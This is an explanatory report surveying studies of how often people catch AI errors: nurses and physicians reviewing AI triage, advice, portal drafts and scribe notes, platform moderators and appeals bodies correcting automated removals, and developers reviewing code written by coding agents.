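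If a program that monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, misses a case, the error will be corrected only if a nurse or doctor becomes worried about the patient without an alert.

In emergency triage, the nurse is therefore often the only person who can correct the AI's urgency level before it takes effect. Nurses also make mistakes without AI. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* notes that triage decisions vary between providers and that a first impression of a patient as stable can lead a nurse to assign a less urgent level. If the AI works from the same complaint and vital signs, the patients it ranks too low may often look well to the nurse too. The nurse's overall accuracy would then overstate how many of the AI's errors the nurse catches, as with the hard-to-see cancers.

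### Nurses and physicians judging an AI's advice

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured how often clinicians reject wrong advice, though the advice concerned diagnosis and treatment rather than urgency. They recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. It was right in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11.

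| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations (680) | 568 (84%) | 112 (16%) |
| Wrong recommendations (748) | 374 (50%) | 374 (50%) |

Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, and they rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. But they often did not reject those recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that clinicians who trust a wrong recommendation less will not necessarily reject it, so designers cannot use trust ratings as a substitute for counting decisions.

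Several features of the experiment should have made participants more careful than usual. The AI was wrong more than half the time, participants learned after each case whether it had been right, and they gained or lost points for their decisions. The true acceptance rate for wrong recommendations may be slightly higher than 50%, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. If all 50 concerned wrong recommendations, participants accepted about 54% of those they answered.

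Other features of the study could have made participants do worse than they would at work. Diagnosing these cases is not most nurses' usual job, and one of the two groups had only 45 seconds per case. The researchers did not verify participants' credentials. The study also had no cases without AI advice, so we cannot tell how many participants would have reached the wrong diagnosis unaided.

The 112 rejections of correct advice matter more if the AI is accurate. If clinicians rejected advice at the same rates with an AI that was right in 900 of 1,000 cases, they would reject 50 of its 100 wrong recommendations and about 148 of its 900 correct ones. Wrongful rejections would outnumber justified ones whenever the AI was wrong in fewer than about a quarter of cases. These figures are rough, because people would probably reject less advice from a better AI. Rejecting advice also doesn't settle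 the final diagnosis, since a clinician who rejects a correct diagnosis may still reach it independently, and one who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

### Four faulty replies

Answering patients' messages can also involve triage, because the reply may determine whether a patient seeks urgent care. Many American health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some use AI to draft the replies. In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians correct such drafts. In their simulation, described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed draft replies to 18 messages. Four of the drafts contained errors.

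Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four faulty drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood.

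Each of the four faulty drafts had an error that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the errors, and all but one physician sent at least one reply that still contained an error. Only five flagged the problem in the reply about the child.

That reply would have the same effect as a wrong triage level. To the parent, it would look like a doctor's confirmation that the illness is minor, so they may keep the child at home. The error could then be corrected only if the parent wrote again or took the child to hospital.

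The number of physicians who edited a draft is a poor guide to the number who corrected it. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. According to a summary by Epocrates, however, 13 to 15 failed to deal adequately with each error. So for each faulty draft, between four and eight physicians changed the wording but still sent the error. An organisation that logged edits would have recorded these physicians as active reviewers.

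In a survey after the exercise, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, 80% said it reduced their mental workload and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. These answers fit the results, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no error and may well have been useful. They also show that reviewers' satisfaction is a poor measure of how many errors they catch. Biro and colleagues suggested that the large share of sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

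The experiment was so small that one physician's response changes the result for a draft by five percentage points, and four errors are too few to show which kinds are hardest to catch. Every message came with a draft, so the experiment, unlike the Nottingham mammography study, cannot separate errors physicians would have made anyway from those the AI caused. Some physicians might have overlooked the signs of ketoacidosis even when writing their own reply. The one-third catch rate still measures what a designer needs to know about the drafts, because it covers errors from both causes.

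### Most drafts go unused

In daily practice, clinicians can ignore an AI draft and write their own reply, and they usually do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of these tools. In one live trial, staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In another, the average was 20%. In a third, the rate rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a later period, when nurses had joined the physicians. Staff in that trial used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

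Later evidence is similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians made little use of drafts in live trials and almost always needed to edit them before sending. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and needed a physician to correct them.

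A serious objection to applying the results of Biro and colleagues directly to a clinic is that an error in an unused draft is not sent to the patient, whether or not anyone noticed it. If staff used 20% of drafts, chose faulty ones as often as sound ones, and missed two thirds of the errors in those they used, about 13% of faulty drafts would reach patients with the error uncorrected, compared with 67% in the simulation.

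The real share could be lower or higher. If clinicians discard drafts that look wrong, they use faulty drafts less often than sound ones. But they also reject drafts for their tone or for not answering the question, which does not filter out errors. A fluent but wrong reply about a stomach virus might look more usable than a clumsy but correct one. The usage figures cannot show whether the real share is lower or higher, because they do not include the error rate among the drafts clinicians chose.

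Time records suggest that clinicians read the drafts. In a trial of 10,679 replies that Hu and colleagues summarise, physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they wrote longer replies. Some kept the draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. The protection against faulty drafts therefore comes partly from extra work, and it may weaken if clinicians use more of the drafts because their quality has improved.

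In medicine, even a small share of uncorrected errors can matter. Hu and colleagues cite a test using 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If such drafts reached patients uncorrected at the 13% rate in the example above, clinicians would send about nine dangerous messages for every 1,000 drafts. This calculation combines different specialties and an assumed usage rate, so it indicates only that low use of drafts may not protect patients enough.

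### Counting errors in AI-written notes

A doctor has less freedom to ignore an AI scribe's draft, because the scribe saves time by writing the note. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts for errors. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of these drafts left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information and 9.3% wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One omitted a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

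These figures count only the errors that the physicians noticed, so they don't show what share of all errors the physicians caught. The physicians usually checked notes on the day of the visit, with a median delay of about four hours, which should have helped them remember what the patient had said.

The pilot also recorded how much the physicians edited, but only for 960 notes. They changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. An untouched note may be correct, and a heavily edited one may reflect a doctor's preferred style, so these figures, like the edits to the drafted messages, do not show who caught the most errors.

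In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors independently of the doctor. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to compare the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. An outside clinician judged 12 of the verified failures and agreed with all of them.

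The doctor who was present should easily recognise some of these errors. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note included examination findings describing the rash. Once the doctor signs such a note, a colleague who reads it later has no obvious reason to doubt that the examination happened. Like the triage nurse, the signing doctor may be the last person able to correct the error before others act on it.

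The number of errors found depends on the standard used to count them. When Fox and colleagues told an AI reviewer to reject every suspected error that it could reasonably defend as acceptable, it confirmed 9.3% of them. With a lenient instruction, the same model confirmed 79.0% of the same suspected errors. A catch rate is the share of errors that get corrected, so it also depends on the standard. A doctor who corrected 20 errors in a set of notes would have a catch rate of 50% if a strict auditor counted 40 errors, but 10% if a lenient one counted 200. Two catch rates are therefore comparable only if the same standard applies to both.

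The standard may also help explain why estimates of omissions differ. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in earlier audits, but 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' study. The shares of notes with omissions are closer, at 15.4% in Fox and colleagues' study and 18% at Davis.

### How often people notice what is missing

In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected the published figures on how often people detect omissions, but did not test any human reviewers. The three relevant studies gave their readers quite different tasks.

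In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare AI summaries with the full source text, either a conversation with a patient or a hospital record. The clinicians highlighted important information missing from each summary and then edited the summary. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 12 radiologists proofread 100 reports in which researchers had planted 64 errors, including 12 omissions.

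| Study | What the readers checked | What they could compare it with | Omissions noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | AI-drafted replies | The patient's message | About a quarter to a third |
| Bedi and colleagues | AI summaries | The full source text | 50.4% |
| *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports* | Radiology reports | The rest of the report | 61.8% |

The radiology figure is the least relevant to AI scribes. According to Fox and colleagues, the omissions were missing words that a reader could detect from the report itself, which is easier than noticing that a whole symptom is absent. The reports were also not AI-written notes, and half of them contained errors, so the radiologists had good reason to look carefully. Individual readers still noticed between 42% and 92% of the omissions. Pooling the results by seniority gives detection rates of 75% for senior radiologists,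 67% for attending radiologists, who rank below them, and 44% for residents.

Omissions were not much harder to notice than other errors in this experiment. The 12 radiologists found about 65% of all planted errors and 62% of omissions. Fox and colleagues found that physicians in Biro's experiment also caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates. AI judges of clinical notes, by contrast, detect added or altered information much better than missing information. The human evidence is thin, but it suggests that doctors miss many errors of both kinds and that omissions are not especially hard to notice when the reader has something to compare the draft with.

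The comparison may be less favourable in a clinic, where the doctor usually checks a note from memory. Fox and colleagues regard the 50.4% of omissions found by Bedi's clinicians as an optimistic upper bound, because these readers had the source text beside them. They also knew to look for missing information. However, some of the remaining omissions may have been matters of judgement. An AI model decided which sentences were important enough to count, and two clinicians who independently labelled a sample did not fully agree with each other.

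Nobody has published a figure for omissions in which a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a drug allergy might be absent from the allergy list but mentioned in the patient's history. The signing doctor may see the mention and assume that the note is complete, while a colleague who checks only the list will miss the allergy. Facts are commonly repeated within notes, and Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in their corrected reference notes appeared in more than one place.

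Checking against the source also takes time. Bedi's clinicians, working unaided, spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review and still missed half of the omissions. At that pace, a doctor with 60 notes a week would spend more than 11 hours reviewing them, whereas the minister in the Ontario case said AI scribes saved five to seven hours a week. Ordinary clinic notes should take less time than the longer hospital records in this experiment, and the clinicians' time included highlighting and editing. But a doctor who keeps most of the time saved cannot be checking this thoroughly, and a quicker check from memory probably catches fewer than half of the omissions.

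## Do moderators and appeals correct automated content decisions?

On social media platforms, a program usually acts on a post before a person reviews it, if anyone ever does, whereas a doctor sees an AI scribe's note before signing it. The program, called a classifier, estimates how likely each new post is to break the platform's rules. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the classifier may then remove the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, leave it alone, or select it for a moderator to review.

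Who can still correct a program's mistake depends on what the program did with the post, and whether anyone reviews it depends largely on what users do. If the program queues a harmless post, a moderator can clear it. If it removes the post outright, a person will normally look at it only if the author appeals. If it leaves a threat online, someone has to report the threat, and if the platform rejects the report, that person has to complain again. An outside dispute body sees only the cases that users pursue beyond the platform.

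### Rule-breaking posts that stay up

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured how many violations go uncorrected. They sampled 540,000 tweets posted on Twitter (now X) on 21 September 2022, had three trained native speakers label each one, and checked five months later which were still online. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still there, and violent hate was no more likely to have disappeared than other hate. Some users may have deleted their own tweets, and only 8.6% of the hateful tweets were gone because Twitter had suspended the account.

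No classifier in the study could find most hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. But half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the classifiers scored highest, so moderators who reviewed the highest-scoring tweets first would find many of them quickly. In a simulation of this arrangement, the number of moderators that Twitter reported could prevent only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages, because there were too few moderators to review enough of the tweets.

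The platforms' own figures also show that automated moderation misses many violations. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish regular reports on moderation, which have followed a common template since July 2025. The template includes the recall of automated moderation, which is the share of violations that the program finds. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports in this format. Facebook reported a recall of 52%, Instagram 73% and TikTok 94%.

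Facebook also gave an accuracy of 100%, which is possible even when a program misses many violations. Suppose that 1,000 posts in a million break the rules. A program that finds 520 of them and wrongly flags 22 harmless posts makes 502 mistakes. It classifies 99.95% of all posts correctly, which rounds to 100%, but misses almost half of the violations.

These figures may be unreliable. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts, which may only reflect how it counts. Trujillo and colleagues also found that all eight platforms' reports were inconsistent with the records of individual decisions they send to a public EU database. For example, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated.

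Users can catch some of the misses. In the first half of 2025, people in the EU made 1.94 million complaints about posts that they had reported and Facebook had left up. Facebook then removed about 190,000 posts, or one for every ten complaints. The number of people who reach the complaint stage depends partly on the design of the reporting form. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram took several steps and burdened users unnecessarily, according to the American Society of International Law.

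AI can help users write reports, but it can also mislead them. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested an "evaluative" assistant, designed to help people weigh the possible answers themselves. When the AI was wrong, people using this assistant identified the relevant legal provision more accurately, but their explanations of why the content was illegal did not reliably improve.

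### How many automated removals are wrong?

Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. Users complained about 2.25 million removals, and Facebook reversed 35% of these, restoring 786,000 items. The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide.

TikTok relies on automation even more. According to Social Media Today, it removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them without human review, and reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct. Those figures imply that about 2.5 million of about 105 million automated removals were wrong.

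Meta reports an automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions that it later reversed, of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. It notes that not every restored post had been removed in error and that not every error leads to a restoration. TikTok similarly used the outcomes of users' appeals to assess automation in its *DSA Transparency Report* (2023). Under either method, a wrongful removal counts as correct if the user whose post was removed does not appeal. The classifier would therefore look more accurate if few people used the appeal process.

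A single average can also hide large differences. The overturn rate for unpaid content on Facebook was 10.7% in English, 20.6% in Spanish and 23.1% in Italian. The lowest rate for any EU language was 5.9%, for Slovenian. This is still above the combined rate of 4.1%, so the combined rate must include many other actions that Meta seldom reversed. A higher rate in one language could mean that the classifier makes more mistakes in that language, that more of its speakers appeal, or that reviewers are more willing to restore posts.

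TikTok's stated accuracy fell as its way of reporting changed. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2% and 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. Six months later, the stated accuracy was 97.6%, with four times as many removals. The new EU template came into force in between, so TikTok may have changed what it counts, and the drop does not show that its software got worse.

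TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million (4.8%) after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That percentage is twice the error rate TikTok stated for automated decisions in the EU. But the worldwide figure includes removals by people, and TikTok may reinstate a video for reasons other than a mistake.

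The error rate is also often expressed as a share of all content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. Most of those posts were never at risk of removal. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the company removed less than 1% of content for breaking its rules. If the true figures were 1% and 0.1%, one removal in ten would be a mistake. Nightingale, writing in The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reports that Meta's percentage for the third quarter of 2025 represents more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

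### Why a reversal rate is not a catch rate

Facebook's 35% reversal rate is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Even a perfect reviewer will have a low reversal rate if many people complain about correct removals, and a careless reviewer may have a high one if only people with a strong case complain. In Meta's figures for Facebook, how often people complain also varies greatly with the reason for the removal.

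| Reason for removal | Removals | Made by automation | Complaints per 100 removals | Restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 3.6 | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 13.7 | 55 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 91% | 2.6 | 94 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 23.0 | 17 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 21.4 | 12 |
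| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 9.5 | 35 |

People rarely complained about removals on cybersecurity grounds, but Facebook restored 38,730 items after 41,393 complaints. If most of the restored items were harmless, human review corrected automated mistakes on a large scale. These figures are weak evidence about whether the other 1.5 million removals in the category were correct. Those may have been malicious links whose senders had no reason to complain, or harmless posts whose authors did not bother.

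An appeal can help people who did not make one. Facebook keeps a list of known violations and automatically removes new posts that match an entry. If an entry draws an abnormal number of successful appeals, Meta's staff review it again. Deleting a faulty entry stops the automatic removal of further copies.

The share of all wrongful removals that appeals correct depends on how many errors there are among the removals that nobody complained about:

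share corrected = R ÷ (R + u × S)

Here R is the number of restored posts (0.79 million), S is the number of removals without a complaint (about 21.5 million), and u is the share of those removals that were wrong. Meta publishes R and the figures needed to calculate S, but not u. The calculation assumes for now that reviewers decide every complaint correctly. It also assumes that all complaints concern removals from the same six months, although some concern earlier removals.

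| Share of removals without a complaint that were wrong (u) | Total wrongful removals | Share corrected by appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 million | 100% |
| 1% | 1.0 million | 78% |
| 5% | 1.9 million | 42% |
| 10% | 2.9 million | 27% |
| 35% | 8.3 million | 9% |

The same 35% reversal rate could mean that appeals correct every wrongful removal or fewer than one in ten. The last row assumes that people who complain are no more likely to be right than people who don't, which is probably too pessimistic, since someone who has posted an obvious scam has little hope of winning. The first row assumes that every wronged user notices the removal, thinks an appeal is worthwhile and completes the form. The true figure must lie between the two, and a platform could estimate it by having people check a random sample of removals that drew no complaint. Meta audits random samples of decisions by its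 algorithms and reviewers, but its DSA report gives the overturn rate as the indicator of accuracy.

Reviewers also make mistakes on the posts they do review. Facebook turned down about 1.47 million complaints. If one in ten of these were justified, reviewers would have upheld 147,000 wrongful removals. They would then have corrected 84% of the wrongful removals they reviewed (786,000 of 933,000), although the reversal rate would still be 35%.

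Many posts have no undisputed right answer against which to count errors. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) note that volunteer moderators in online communities disagree at modest but concerning rates. Their software predicts which cases moderators are likely to disagree about, so that a panel can decide them. When a second moderator reverses a decision in such a case, the reversal may only reflect a different judgement rather than correct an error.

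### What outside dispute bodies add

The DSA also lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. From April 2025 to March 2026, one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where its staff could examine the content (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

| Type of dispute | Platform's decision overturned after review |
|---|---|
| Post removed | 52% |
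| Post left up | 63% |
| Account suspended | 35% |

For posts removed from Facebook, the share was 55%, compared with the 35% of complaints that Facebook upheld. This does not show that the outside reviewers are better at finding errors, because they see different cases. Their cases come from people who knew about the centre and cared enough to fill in another form, and some come from organisations that campaign against hate speech or similar content. The centre also excludes some subjects, such as impersonation and copyright.

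The platforms influence the selection too. In 72% of its decisions, the centre never received the content from the platform and decided for the user by default. Counting these decisions as reversals would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%, although nobody had examined whether the platform was right. Excluding them leaves only cases where the platform supplied the content, which may be unusually easy or hard to defend.

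According to the European Commission, outside bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, while platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the DSA took effect. But outside bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 187 Facebook removals in a year after reviewing the content, while Facebook restored about 4,300 items a day after user complaints.

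Outside review can still correct mistakes that survive the platform's own process. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's nude picture although the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required. The photographer appealed to the centre in December 2025, the centre overturned the removal, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. The centre takes 65 days on average to decide, and its decisions are not binding. A correction that comes after two or three months may be of some use for a portfolio picture but of little use for a post about an election the following week.

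### Do moderators follow a wrong label?

Moderators who see a program's reasons might follow them, as the radiologists in Nottingham followed an AI when it flagged nothing. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 short texts, 800 in each of three forms: the post alone, the post with the rule it supposedly broke, and the post with the offending words highlighted and labelled. To imitate an imperfect program, the researchers included 10% harmless posts and another 10% that broke the rules but came with a wrong explanation.

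The highlights made moderators 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post, while quoting the rule had no effect on speed. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on the harmless posts or those with wrong explanations. Most moderators ignored the quoted rule unless in doubt, but 60% said they used the highlights consistently.

These results are more encouraging than the mammography results, and the difference between the tasks may explain why. A moderator can read an entire short post in seconds, so a highlight does not draw attention away from a large unsearched area. The moderators were also experienced, and errors in one of every five explanations regularly reminded them not to trust the program.

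But the experiment tested only one kind of mistake, because every post was presented as reported for potential harm and every explanation pointed towards a violation. No moderator saw a harmful post labelled safe, the equivalent of an unmarked cancer. The task also differed because even moderators who saw no explanations knew the posts were under suspicion.

The moderators' overall accuracy also shows little about how many harmless posts they would clear after a classifier wrongly flagged them. Without explanations, individual moderators agreed with the dataset's labels on 73% to 92% of posts. But 90% of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator who marked every post as a violation would have scored 90%. The labels also came from crowdworkers, who may have been wrong where the professional moderators disagreed with them.

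Evidence from Wikipedia suggests that a program's flag can influence both the first decision and later checks. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020) examined a system that highlights possibly damaging edits for volunteer moderators. Flagged edits were more likely to be reverted, and other editors were less likely to undo those reversions. Fewer reversions may have been undone because the flags helped moderators choose edits that deserved reverting, or because they discouraged later editors from questioning the decision.

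Moderators have little time for each post. Those at Snapchat averaged 18 seconds, or almost 200 posts an hour without a break. Without explanations, the fastest averaged under 7 seconds and the slowest 45. Such time pressure can reduce how many errors a reviewer catches.

### Banned accounts and fewer moderators

Wrongful bans are harder to correct than wrongful removals of single posts. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 97% of them automatically. Users complained 3.8 million times and Facebook restored 862,000 accounts, which is 23% of complaints but only 0.8% of closures. The 23% restoration rate cannot be applied to all closures, because most were for "account integrity", a category likely to include many fake accounts whose operators open new ones instead of complaining. For a real user, the ban continues while the complaint is pending and cuts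 off access to everything on Facebook.

Users who turn to an outside body seldom get a real review either. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes over suspensions in mid-2025, and these soon became its largest category. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, over 5,000 of them within its remit, but had reviewed the content behind fewer than 150. Platforms often said they could not find the post that had led to the ban, or sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, has agreed to examine how Meta disables accounts.

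Software faults can also create mistakes faster than individual appeals can correct them. Late in 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period. Someone has to notice such a fault and switch it off, and Meta's engineers watch for signals that include a sudden rise in successful appeals.

Meta is introducing more advanced AI for enforcement, and TikTok has cut its moderation staff. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 but 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026, when automation made 94.1% of its roughly 104 million removals. Asked about changes at TikTok, Virkkunen (2025) replied in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the DSA allows automated moderation and sets no specific rules on resources, though platforms must handle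 complaints effectively. Better classifiers could justify a smaller staff if they left fewer mistakes to correct. TikTok's published removal and staffing figures can't show whether this is happening, because they don't distinguish wrongful removals that nobody appeals from correct removals.

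## Do code reviewers catch defects in AI-written code?

Software teams usually check a change before it takes effect, whereas social media platforms often act on a post first and hear complaints later. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request containing the new code and a description of what it does. The platform that hosts the program, such as GitHub, runs automated tests on the new code. Another developer then reads the changed lines, comments on them, and approves the request or asks for corrections. Merging the request makes the change part of the program. The author of a pull request may now be a coding agent, an AI system that plans a change, edits the files, runs the tests and submits the request by itself.

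Even before AI wrote much of the code, reviewers missed many defects. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, mostly software developers, to review a change to five short files, without telling them that two of the files each contained a planted defect. One defect denied a discount to customers who were entitled to it, and the other doubled the cost of shipping to the UK. The discount defect was found by 52 participants and the shipping defect by 50, so reviewers caught 48% of the planted defects overall, and 30 participants found neither. File order also affected the results, as 61% of participants found the discount defect when it was in the first file but only 36% did when it was in the last.

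Participants who found one defect were not noticeably more likely to find the other, so finding one defect is weak evidence that a reviewer has read the rest of the change carefully.

### Does a person look at the code at all?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 reviewed requests, 59% had comments only from AI tools, 10% only from people, and 31% from both. People therefore left recorded comments on 16% of all the pull requests.

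Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written requests within the same projects, and most of the difference disappeared. The difference therefore does not show that people neglect code because an AI wrote it.

| Pull requests in the same projects | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
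| With visible involvement of a person | 30% | 31% |
| With comments only from people, as a share of those reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that instruct an AI agent | 26% | 2% |

The low overall figure comes largely from the other projects, for which the sample had no human-written requests. In those projects, 74% of the agents' requests had no recorded review. Agents may be most active in projects where little code is reviewed at all.

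Within the shared projects, people were involved about equally often but did different things. In a quarter of their comments on agent-written requests, they told an agent what to do, such as fix a failed test. A reviewer could write such an instruction after studying the code or after glancing at an error message. Some of the other comments were not evaluations either, since Duma and colleagues count remarks such as "done", "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review.

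A missing comment also doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a reviewer can approve a request silently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counted how many merged requests had a formal review by someone other than the author, a measure that should include silent approvals. It covered open-source projects from 224 organisations with AI projects. About 80% of requests without detectable AI use had such a review. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Only 20% to 26% of these merged requests had a human comment on specific lines, so many approvals must have come without one.

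Reviewers have long approved code without commenting on it. For a 2022 study, Fregnan and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests, and only 12% of them had a human review comment.

The largest gap in human review in Bodkin and colleagues' data concerns 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 requests in a single quarter, which the study calls fleet operators. Fewer than 30% of their merged requests had a human review, compared with about 50% in early 2024. Part of the fall came from a change in which projects were active, since the rate was about 40% in a fixed set of projects. The study defined these accounts by volume and did not check whether they used AI. Some of their requests may be routine updates that need little review. But if a coding agent works through such an account, defects in its code will often be merged without anyone having checked for them.

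*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on agent-written code than on human-written code. This is compatible with the earlier result, despite the apparent conflict, because the study counted only changes that had drawn a comment. People may discuss an agent's code at greater length once they start, while still leaving many of its requests without comment. The extra rounds can come from closer scrutiny or from an agent that misunderstood the first remark. They did not lead to more repairs, since discussions involving AI were followed by a related change less often than discussions between people about human-written code.

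Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough*), 61% said they required more evidence before approving it. If doubts remained, 44% would block AI-written code, while 19% would block human-written code. They may not act on these intentions. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

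### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people notice a silent defect, a fault that passes the visible checks and gives no sign of failure. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, faulty code that failed the supplied checks in two, and faulty code that passed them in the other two. When code failed, a message explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

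Participants readily identified the faults that the checks exposed, but they fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident in the faulty code they handed in as in the code they had repaired.

Participants took at least one step beyond the checks in 65 of the 71 failures, but that step often could not have revealed the defect.

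| What happened in the 43 failures | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to look over its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example in the task description nor running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal the mistake. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should be zero. Running the code could therefore help participants only if they thought to test a case like this.

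Participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects (45%), counting the two they fixed without such a targeted check, and repaired 28 of those 32 (88%). Most of the unrepaired defects were therefore ones they had not noticed. Time was a better sign of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, including the time spent getting the agent to write the code. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference.

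After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately. Their confidence barely changed.

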